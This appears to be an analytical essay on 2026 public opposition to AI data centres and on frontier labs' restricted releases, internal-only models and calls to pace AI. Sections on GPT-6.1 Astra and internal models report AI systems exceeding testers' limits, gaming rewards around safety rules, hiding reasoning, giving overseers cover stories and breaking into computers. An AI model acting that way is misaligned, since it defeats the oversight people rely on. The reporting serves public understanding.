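Few people who oppose local AI data centres mention AI first when asked to explain why in their own words. In *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, Jones (2026) reports a Gallup poll in which 71% of Americans opposed a local data centre, compared with 53% who opposed a local nuclear power station. Half of those opposed to a data centre cited its use of resources such as water and energy. About a fifth cited local quality of life, a similar share cited costs such as higher bills, and 16% cited pollution, including noise. Most of the remaining reasons were concerns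 about AI.

People cite concerns about AI more often when a survey lists them as options. In Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026), 59% said they would consider higher energy or water prices, 50% environmental damage, 44% job losses from AI or automation, and 37% AI changing society for the worse. AI therefore seems to be a secondary concern that many people share but few mention first.

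The strongest evidence that opposition to data centres is separate from opposition to AI comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026). Between the spring and summer of 2026, opposition to local data centres rose from 49% to 61%, while opinion of AI's effect on the country hardly changed. People who never used AI were much more likely than heavy users to expect that effect to be negative (54% compared with 29%), but only slightly more likely to oppose a data centre nearby (64% compared with 60%). If people opposed data centres mainly because they opposed AI, heavy users should have been much less likely to oppose them.

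Public records from seven of Gutierrez's cases match the surveys. He found five kinds of objection across his projects: strain on water, roads and the grid; damage to the countryside; health; energy costs; and secrecy. Secrecy was the most consistent complaint in the seven cases, and none of the five was about AI itself. However, zoning hearings are about land use, so a resident who fears superintelligence has little reason to say so to a planning board that can do nothing about it, and will probably have more influence by talking about the water supply.

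Another way to test the objection is to ask how much money would overcome it. In the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), the median person who did not support a local data centre would have supported one in return for a one-time tax rebate of $10,000. About 22% would have required more than $1 million. Most people who would take $10,000 are probably not opposed to advanced AI on principle, though some may think it is coming anyway and prefer to be paid.

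There is little sign so far that people are getting used to data centres. An August 2026 poll found 75% opposed to one nearby, after a swing of 33 points in a year (NationofChange, *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home*, 2026). Stockholm's residents also turned against the congestion charge just before it started, so the poll does not show how people will feel about a data centre after living beside it for five years. Northern Virginia is a better guide because it has had data centres for longer than most places. In early 2025, Virginia had 42 of the 142 opposition groups that Data Center Watch had found, though it also had more projects to oppose.

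### Do refused projects move elsewhere?

Some developers withdraw a data centre proposal and later return with another nearby. In spring 2024 Tract withdrew a $14 billion project near Buckeye, Arizona, after residents and city planners objected. That August it announced a similar one near Buckeye's airport, this time with the mayor's support. DC Blox withdrew a $500 million plan near Richmond, Virginia, in November 2024. Three months later it proposed a building a third of the size on a part of the same site that needed no rezoning.

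Nobody seems to have tracked where all the refused projects went. Data Center Watch counts a similar proposal nearby as a new project, so its totals cannot show how much of the blocked capacity developers later built elsewhere.

Refusals may also push data centres towards places less able to resist them. Only two of Gutierrez's 46 projects were in areas with high concentrations of low-income residents, and four were in areas with high concentrations of people of colour. These figures don't show where the stopped projects went next, but a developer looking for the least resistance would notice the pattern.

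Construction as a whole has not slowed. Data Center Frontier's *CBRE* (2026), citing the property company CBRE, reports that companies had a record 7,481 megawatts under construction in the main North American markets in the first half of 2026, up 24.8% in a year. Much of this work was approved in earlier years, so the refusals of 2026 may affect construction later. Only 1.4% of existing space was vacant, which leaves little spare capacity to make up for refused projects.

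In February 2026 the research firm Sightline Climate expected 30% to 50% of the 140 data centres due that year to be delayed, but it also blamed shortages of power and grid equipment (Hiar 2026, *Data center construction delays grow*).

No leading AI developer appears to have postponed a model because a town refused a data centre. A company short of computing power would probably give up a side product first, as OpenAI did with Sora. For now, residents can veto the location of a data centre but not the development of advanced AI. If many large states followed New York, refusals would do more to limit that development, though companies could still build in other countries.

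### Jobs, taxes and national competition

Supporters of data centres mostly make an economic case. In Gallup's survey, 55% of those who favoured a local data centre mentioned jobs and 13% mentioned tax revenue. President Trump argues that communities that refuse them are turning down "tremendous amounts of money" (TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026)). Tax revenue is the stronger argument, because a finished data centre employs few people for its size, though a county that offers a large tax reduction gives up some of that revenue.

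Data centre operators accept that concern about electricity is justified but call fears about water overblown, according to Caltech. Microsoft says its new data centre design uses as little water as a restaurant. In Louisiana, the utility Entergy claims that Meta's payments for power will save other customers $20 billion over 20 years. If the savings are real, they would answer the complaint about bills, but the estimate comes from the company selling the electricity.

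The argument from national competition is harder for a town to answer. Trump wants the United States to be the "AI capital of the world", but a data centre's neighbours put up with the noise while people across the country use the AI. Every town could therefore refuse, even if most of its residents wanted the country to have the computing power. This is a good reason to compensate the neighbours or to decide some of these questions nationally, but it does not show that the country wants the computing power, since there has been no national vote on it.

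### What residents knew before they decided

Residents usually learn much more about a data centre before it opens than the public learns about a model before its release. They can find out its location and often its size, question the developer at a hearing, and visit a similar building in another county. People often learn what a new model can do on the day it comes out, and there is no public hearing beforehand.

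Developers often withhold important facts, including who will use the building and how much water and power it will need. Tom's Hardware reports that one AI data centre project used 29 million gallons of water over fifteen months before low water pressure alerted its neighbours. The complaints about secrecy had an effect because officials still had decisions to make. In Indianapolis, residents found out who was behind the project in time to stop it.

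Residents would learn very little about the AI even from a fully open hearing. A planning board can ask for a noise study but not for safety tests of the models the computers will train, because the company may not have designed those models yet.

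## Claude Mythos, GPT-6 Astra and the limits on public release in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI decided that some of their models were too dangerous for general release. This was a marked change for OpenAI, which, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), had believed that the best way to make AI safe was to put it in many people's hands, so that they "could get used to it and expose its flaws quickly". By autumn 2026, both companies were reserving their most dangerous features for a few chosen organisations, keeping other models to themselves and calling for the whole industry to slow down.

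### Who could use the strongest models

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that a general release would help criminals before anyone could fix them. It therefore restricted access to a programme called Project Glasswing. About a dozen large organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, got access, as did some 40 others that build or maintain important software. They were to use the model to look for flaws in their own systems. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one in the OpenBSD operating system that had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

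Everyone else could read about Mythos but not try it. Anthropic later released a separate line of models, called Fable, to the public. It published a joint safety report on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, and released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Mythos was still closed to the public that month, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI*.

OpenAI limited access to GPT-6 Astra by feature as well as by user. On 1 September it classed Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, the highest in its safety rules. Two days later it began giving the model to selected organisations and said paying ChatGPT customers would get access within days. The public version refuses advanced requests about breaking into computers. OpenAI reserved those abilities for a small group of testers and planned to widen access through its Daybreak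 programme.

Ordinary users could still see much of what Astra could do. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, greeted the release by writing that "AGI has arrived". But users could not try the abilities that had led OpenAI to limit the release, so they had to rely on the company's account of how dangerous those abilities were.

GPT-6.1 Astra never reached customers. OpenAI planned to release it in October but halted the rollout on 28 September after its researchers voiced safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits its testers set. OpenAI held it back because it might take actions nobody had asked for, whereas Anthropic had restricted Mythos mainly because people might misuse it.

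The companies made all these decisions themselves, and OpenAI measured Astra against a threshold it had written. In August the White House was planning to vet frontier models before their wide release, but there were still no formal agreements to pause or slow down, as Siegler (2026) pointed out in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*

### Letting defenders go first

The restricted releases rest on an argument that security specialists have long applied to single flaws. A researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker privately and publishes it only after the maker has had time to repair it. By the same argument, a model that can find thousands of flaws should be released publicly only after there has been time to repair them. If, for example, it finds a flaw in an appointment system that hundreds of hospitals use, the maker has to write a repair and each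 hospital has to install it before criminals can get a model that finds the same flaw.

Altman took this argument further on a podcast in July 2026. According to NDTV, he said companies might have to pace AI development to allow "enough time for society to harden around some of these new capability levels". In 2023 OpenAI had relied mainly on gradual release to give society that time.

*Hardening* is a narrower aim than OpenAI's 2023 aim. It means strengthening defences, whereas OpenAI had promised that people would understand the technology and work out what they wanted from it. A bank's customers can become safer from AI-assisted theft without having an opinion on AI or knowing that the bank has fixed anything.

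As a way to help society adapt, the restricted release of Mythos looks better than the public releases of ChatGPT and Sora, because people can count the flaws that were repaired.

The main weakness of limited release is that it gives defenders little time. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Defenders' head start is therefore likely to last months. Apple can send a fix to most of its phones in that time, but a small clinic may run the same old computer for years. The organisations least able to protect themselves are also the least likely to get early access, so they depend on larger ones to fix the software they share.

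Restricting a model also concentrates power. In June 2026, OpenAI wrote in *built for broad benefit* that the safer future is one in which power is "broadly distributed", so that more of the world can help build resilience. Three months later, it gave only a small group access to Astra's full cyber abilities. The two positions are compatible if the restriction is short, because a few companies that repair widely used software protect many people who will never use the model. They become harder to reconcile the longer the restriction lasts, because the selected organisations also gain a tool that their competitors lack.

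Finally, the argument applies only to dangers that a small group can deal with on everyone's behalf, as Microsoft can by repairing Windows for its users. A group of forty organisations cannot prepare a country for the loss of office jobs or decide for parents what homework is for.

### What use can no longer teach

The older case for iterative deployment depended on the public using something close to the best systems. Altman still spoke in those terms in August 2026, when he said in an interview reported by SiliconANGLE that "society and the model will evolve together". By then only selected organisations could use Mythos, and OpenAI was preparing to split Astra into a public and a reserved version.

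Most people knew of Mythos only through claims in an announcement by the company that had built it. Altman and Sutskever had both called this kind of evidence inadequate. If they are right, restricted release will leave the public badly informed about the most important systems.

However, public use was never a good way to learn about this danger. A plumber can catch a chatbot's mistakes about boilers, but he can't tell from a conversation whether it could break into a bank's computers, and he shouldn't try to find out. Specialists with access to the full model can test this much better. The greater loss is the public's general sense of how capable AI has become. Someone whose idea of AI comes from Fable or the public version of Astra may reasonably but wrongly conclude that she knows roughly what exists.

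### Models that stay inside the company

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. Staff were debating whether to stop releasing frontier models and use them only inside the company, and some wanted to stop training new ones. The sources were anonymous, and alarmed employees may be more willing than others to talk to a journalist. But Amodei confirmed some of the report a few days later, according to *AI leaders beg* (Ya Libnan, 2026).

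The sources gave technical reasons for their alarm. Companies improve models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many ways to do a task and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. A stronger model is better at finding ways to earn the reward without doing the task, including ways around safety rules. Researchers used to catch this by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. According to the sources, the most advanced models now write less of this reasoning, and some have produced cover stories for the people checking them.

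The public has seen a few results from unreleased models. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers were alarmed enough to form an emergency review group. These results show people that powerful unreleased models exist, but not how often the models fail, what they do when no one is watching, or what their makers use them for.

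A model kept inside a company can also affect people outside it. The models that broke into other organisations' computers during the summer of 2026 were in training or under test, and some were unreleased. The people at risk could not opt out by avoiding a product or refusing its terms of service. They learned what had happened from disclosures, some of which came only after a victim had noticed the intrusion or a newspaper had asked about it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility covers how it uses models itself.

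When a model is used only inside the company that built it, the public therefore loses the benefits of iterative deployment but still bears much of the risk. People outside the company can no longer use the model to learn where that risk comes from.

A company can also use an unreleased model to build its successor. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff in the autumn. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers believed that help from AI explained much of the difference. If that continues, the gap between what the public has tried and what companies have built could grow even in a year with no new releases.

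### Appeals to governments and rivals

In July more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a statement called Pacing the Frontier. According to NDTV, it urged Washington to back international work on ways to control how fast advanced AI develops. It did not specify who would have the authority to slow development. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it. OpenAI responded that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", which did not commit it to any action that year.

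Anthropic had already gone further in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, which proposed that the government should be able to block or deter the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. Amodei also wanted President Trump's executive order on AI to make testing mandatory, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* notes that an AI safety bill Anthropic proposed applies only where 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake. A law with that threshold could stop a model that helps people make weapons, but it would not have covered Sora.

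On 6 September Pachocki wrote that he expected and hoped for voluntary slowdowns "until shared safety bars are established". Kumari reports in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* that he added that the companies' own safety policies might eventually have to become mandatory standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies would check.

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed on 12 September. He proposed that companies let independent evaluators work inside them with the same access as employees, that democratic governments and the industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its limits on chip exports. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Anthropic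 immediately committed to the evaluator proposal, and OpenAI soon did the same. The voluntary White House accord later that month recommended similar steps.

Evaluators inside a company can find out much more than a customer can, and they can make a bad decision embarrassing, but they cannot prevent it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz credits the companies with letting evaluators in but says the evaluators have not received everything Amodei promised. He says their access falls short of an employee's, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

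### Two proposals on 30 November

On the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's launch, both companies published new proposals. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman, Brockman and OpenAI, sets out two principles. The first is that there should be limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, which could rise as safeguards improve. The second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each new level of capability, beginning with proof that they can reliably monitor what their models do.

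OpenAI suggests measuring the levels with *perplexity*, alongside other tests. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and a lower figure means better prediction. A perplexity of eight means that the model's uncertainty is, on average, equal to that of a choice among eight equally likely pieces. OpenAI calls this its closest approximation of a model's IQ and promises to publish its own progress. The measure has the advantage of being a single number that is hard to dispute. But laboratories calculate it in different ways, as Pachocki has admitted, and it would miss abilities that a company adds later through reinforcement learning.

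In a post the same day, which NDTV Profit (2026) printed in full, Altman wrote that society will soon have to decide "how much smarter than people we are comfortable with AI becoming". The question is much larger than any in OpenAI's public consultations because it concerns what the company may build, and one possible answer is that AI should not become any smarter than it is now.

OpenAI also wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future. This is a real change, at least on paper, from 2023, when the company argued that stopping was neither possible nor desirable. But it did not say how society would decide. It named no number for the first limit, no institution to set it and no penalty for a developer that ignores it. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's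 statement, the educational technologist Stephen Downes (2026) called it a fancy way "of saying there are no limits". That is harsh, since OpenAI presented the statement as a starting point, but as written, the company could comply by deciding for itself that its safeguards were sufficient.

Unlike OpenAI, Amodei proposed a veto that day, as Anthropic had in June. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that companies' voluntary actions are not enough and outlines a federal law. Companies would have to assess a frontier model's risks before training it and before using it internally, and disclose serious incidents. According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and regulators could block the training or release of one that was too dangerous. States could still pass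 stricter laws in most areas.

The rule on internal use matters most for the public, because it would apply to models that customers never see. Amodei's proposed waiting period would also apply to these models. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve future ones. UA.News reports that he compares this to the control rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor. A regulator could extend the wait, and safety research would get only limited exceptions.

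David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would write rules that only they can afford to follow. A start-up with twenty employees cannot support a three-month audit. Amodei replies that the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, but he leaves regulators to define that threshold, so a small developer cannot yet know whether Sacks is right. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the accusation because, in his view, industries usually capture their regulators slowly and in private, and lose influence once the public starts to care about an issue, as it now does about AI.

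Mowshowitz worries instead that the tests would be too weak. The leading companies already test their models before release and let outsiders test them too. An audit adds little unless someone has to act on a bad result. A company that wants only to satisfy the letter of the law could also write one report for the regulator and another for itself.

Even a strong regulator would not give the public a choice, because its experts would judge whether a model is safe enough and might approve one that most people did not want. But a regulator at least answers to an elected government, and it could refuse to approve a release.

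Other politicians have proposed a ban. Senator Bernie Sanders wants 20-year prison terms for anyone caught developing superintelligence, and a Democratic congresswoman has also called for a ban, according to Tom's Hardware. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI, with the support of Google DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis. By early December none of these proposals had become law, and Ya Libnan wrote that the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay had brought no new laws and "no real enforcement".

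### What the companies paused

Both companies slowed some of their own work while they waited for rules. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August and began releasing Astra six days later. In September it paused the training and testing of its most capable models for safety and security work, at what it called a "real competitive cost".

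Anthropic has delayed the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from text. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company needed time to protect its models from theft and improve their alignment, or how well their behaviour fits human values and intentions. Anthropic was moving more than 100 people to this work and had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. It had also postponed the general release of some frontier models until it could better detect misuse.

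This is a big sacrifice to make voluntarily in a close race, but it is less than a halt. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) points out that smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic itself waits 14 days before using a new model for research on stronger ones, less than a quarter of the shortest period that Amodei wants in law. And if METR is right that the company now improves its models twice as fast as a year ago, six weeks of work after a six-week stop produce about as much progress as twelve weeks did in 2025.

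Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, and its shares rose by 15.9% on the day Amodei announced it. The rise may have had other causes, because a broker recommended the shares that day and a major index added them. Still, it gives some support to sceptics who think that slowing down may suit the companies. Each new model costs much more than the last, so a slower race would make them profitable sooner, as the journalist Reed Albergotti has argued.

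A joint pause may also break antitrust law, because competitors would be agreeing to hold back products. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a coordinated slowdown would be legal. This legal risk helps explain why the companies want governments involved. It also means that without legislation, each company will hold back only for as long as it is willing to fall behind its competitors.

### Did exposure work?

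Supporters of iterative deployment can point to 2026 as the year it succeeded. OpenAI had written in 2023 that developers might have to slow down together at critical moments, and Sutskever had predicted that companies would become more cautious and more willing to cooperate as AI's power became visible. Both have begun to happen. Companies have withheld models they could have sold, their employees have asked for ways to slow the industry, and politicians are debating bans that few of them would have understood in 2021.

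However, the companies changed their minds mostly for reasons other than the public's experience of their products. Anthropic restricted Mythos because of what the model did in its own tests. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of internal results, and the break-ins that caused widespread alarm during the summer involved systems that the public was not using. These events support the idea that people respond to powerful AI when they see what it does, but they are weaker evidence that hundreds of millions of people needed to use a chatbot first. A defender of gradual release could answer that without four years of ChatGPT, hardly anyone would have paid attention to a report about misbehaving software agents. That is plausible, especially for politicians, but nobody can test it.

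Critics who accept that the companies became more cautious can still object that the companies alone decide how long the caution lasts. OpenAI restarted its August training run when it was ready. Amodei says Anthropic will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its own progress. He still considers stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build it first, its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. "If we ever came to believe differently, we would stop," he writes. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei explains neither why he believes companies can build AI safely nor why he expects to notice in time if he is wrong. Employees told Mills they feared executives would put profit before safety.

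Amodei gives the best argument for taking that decision away from him, writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Until Congress or another government acts on that argument, his company can begin training its next model in January if the company itself judges the model safe enough.
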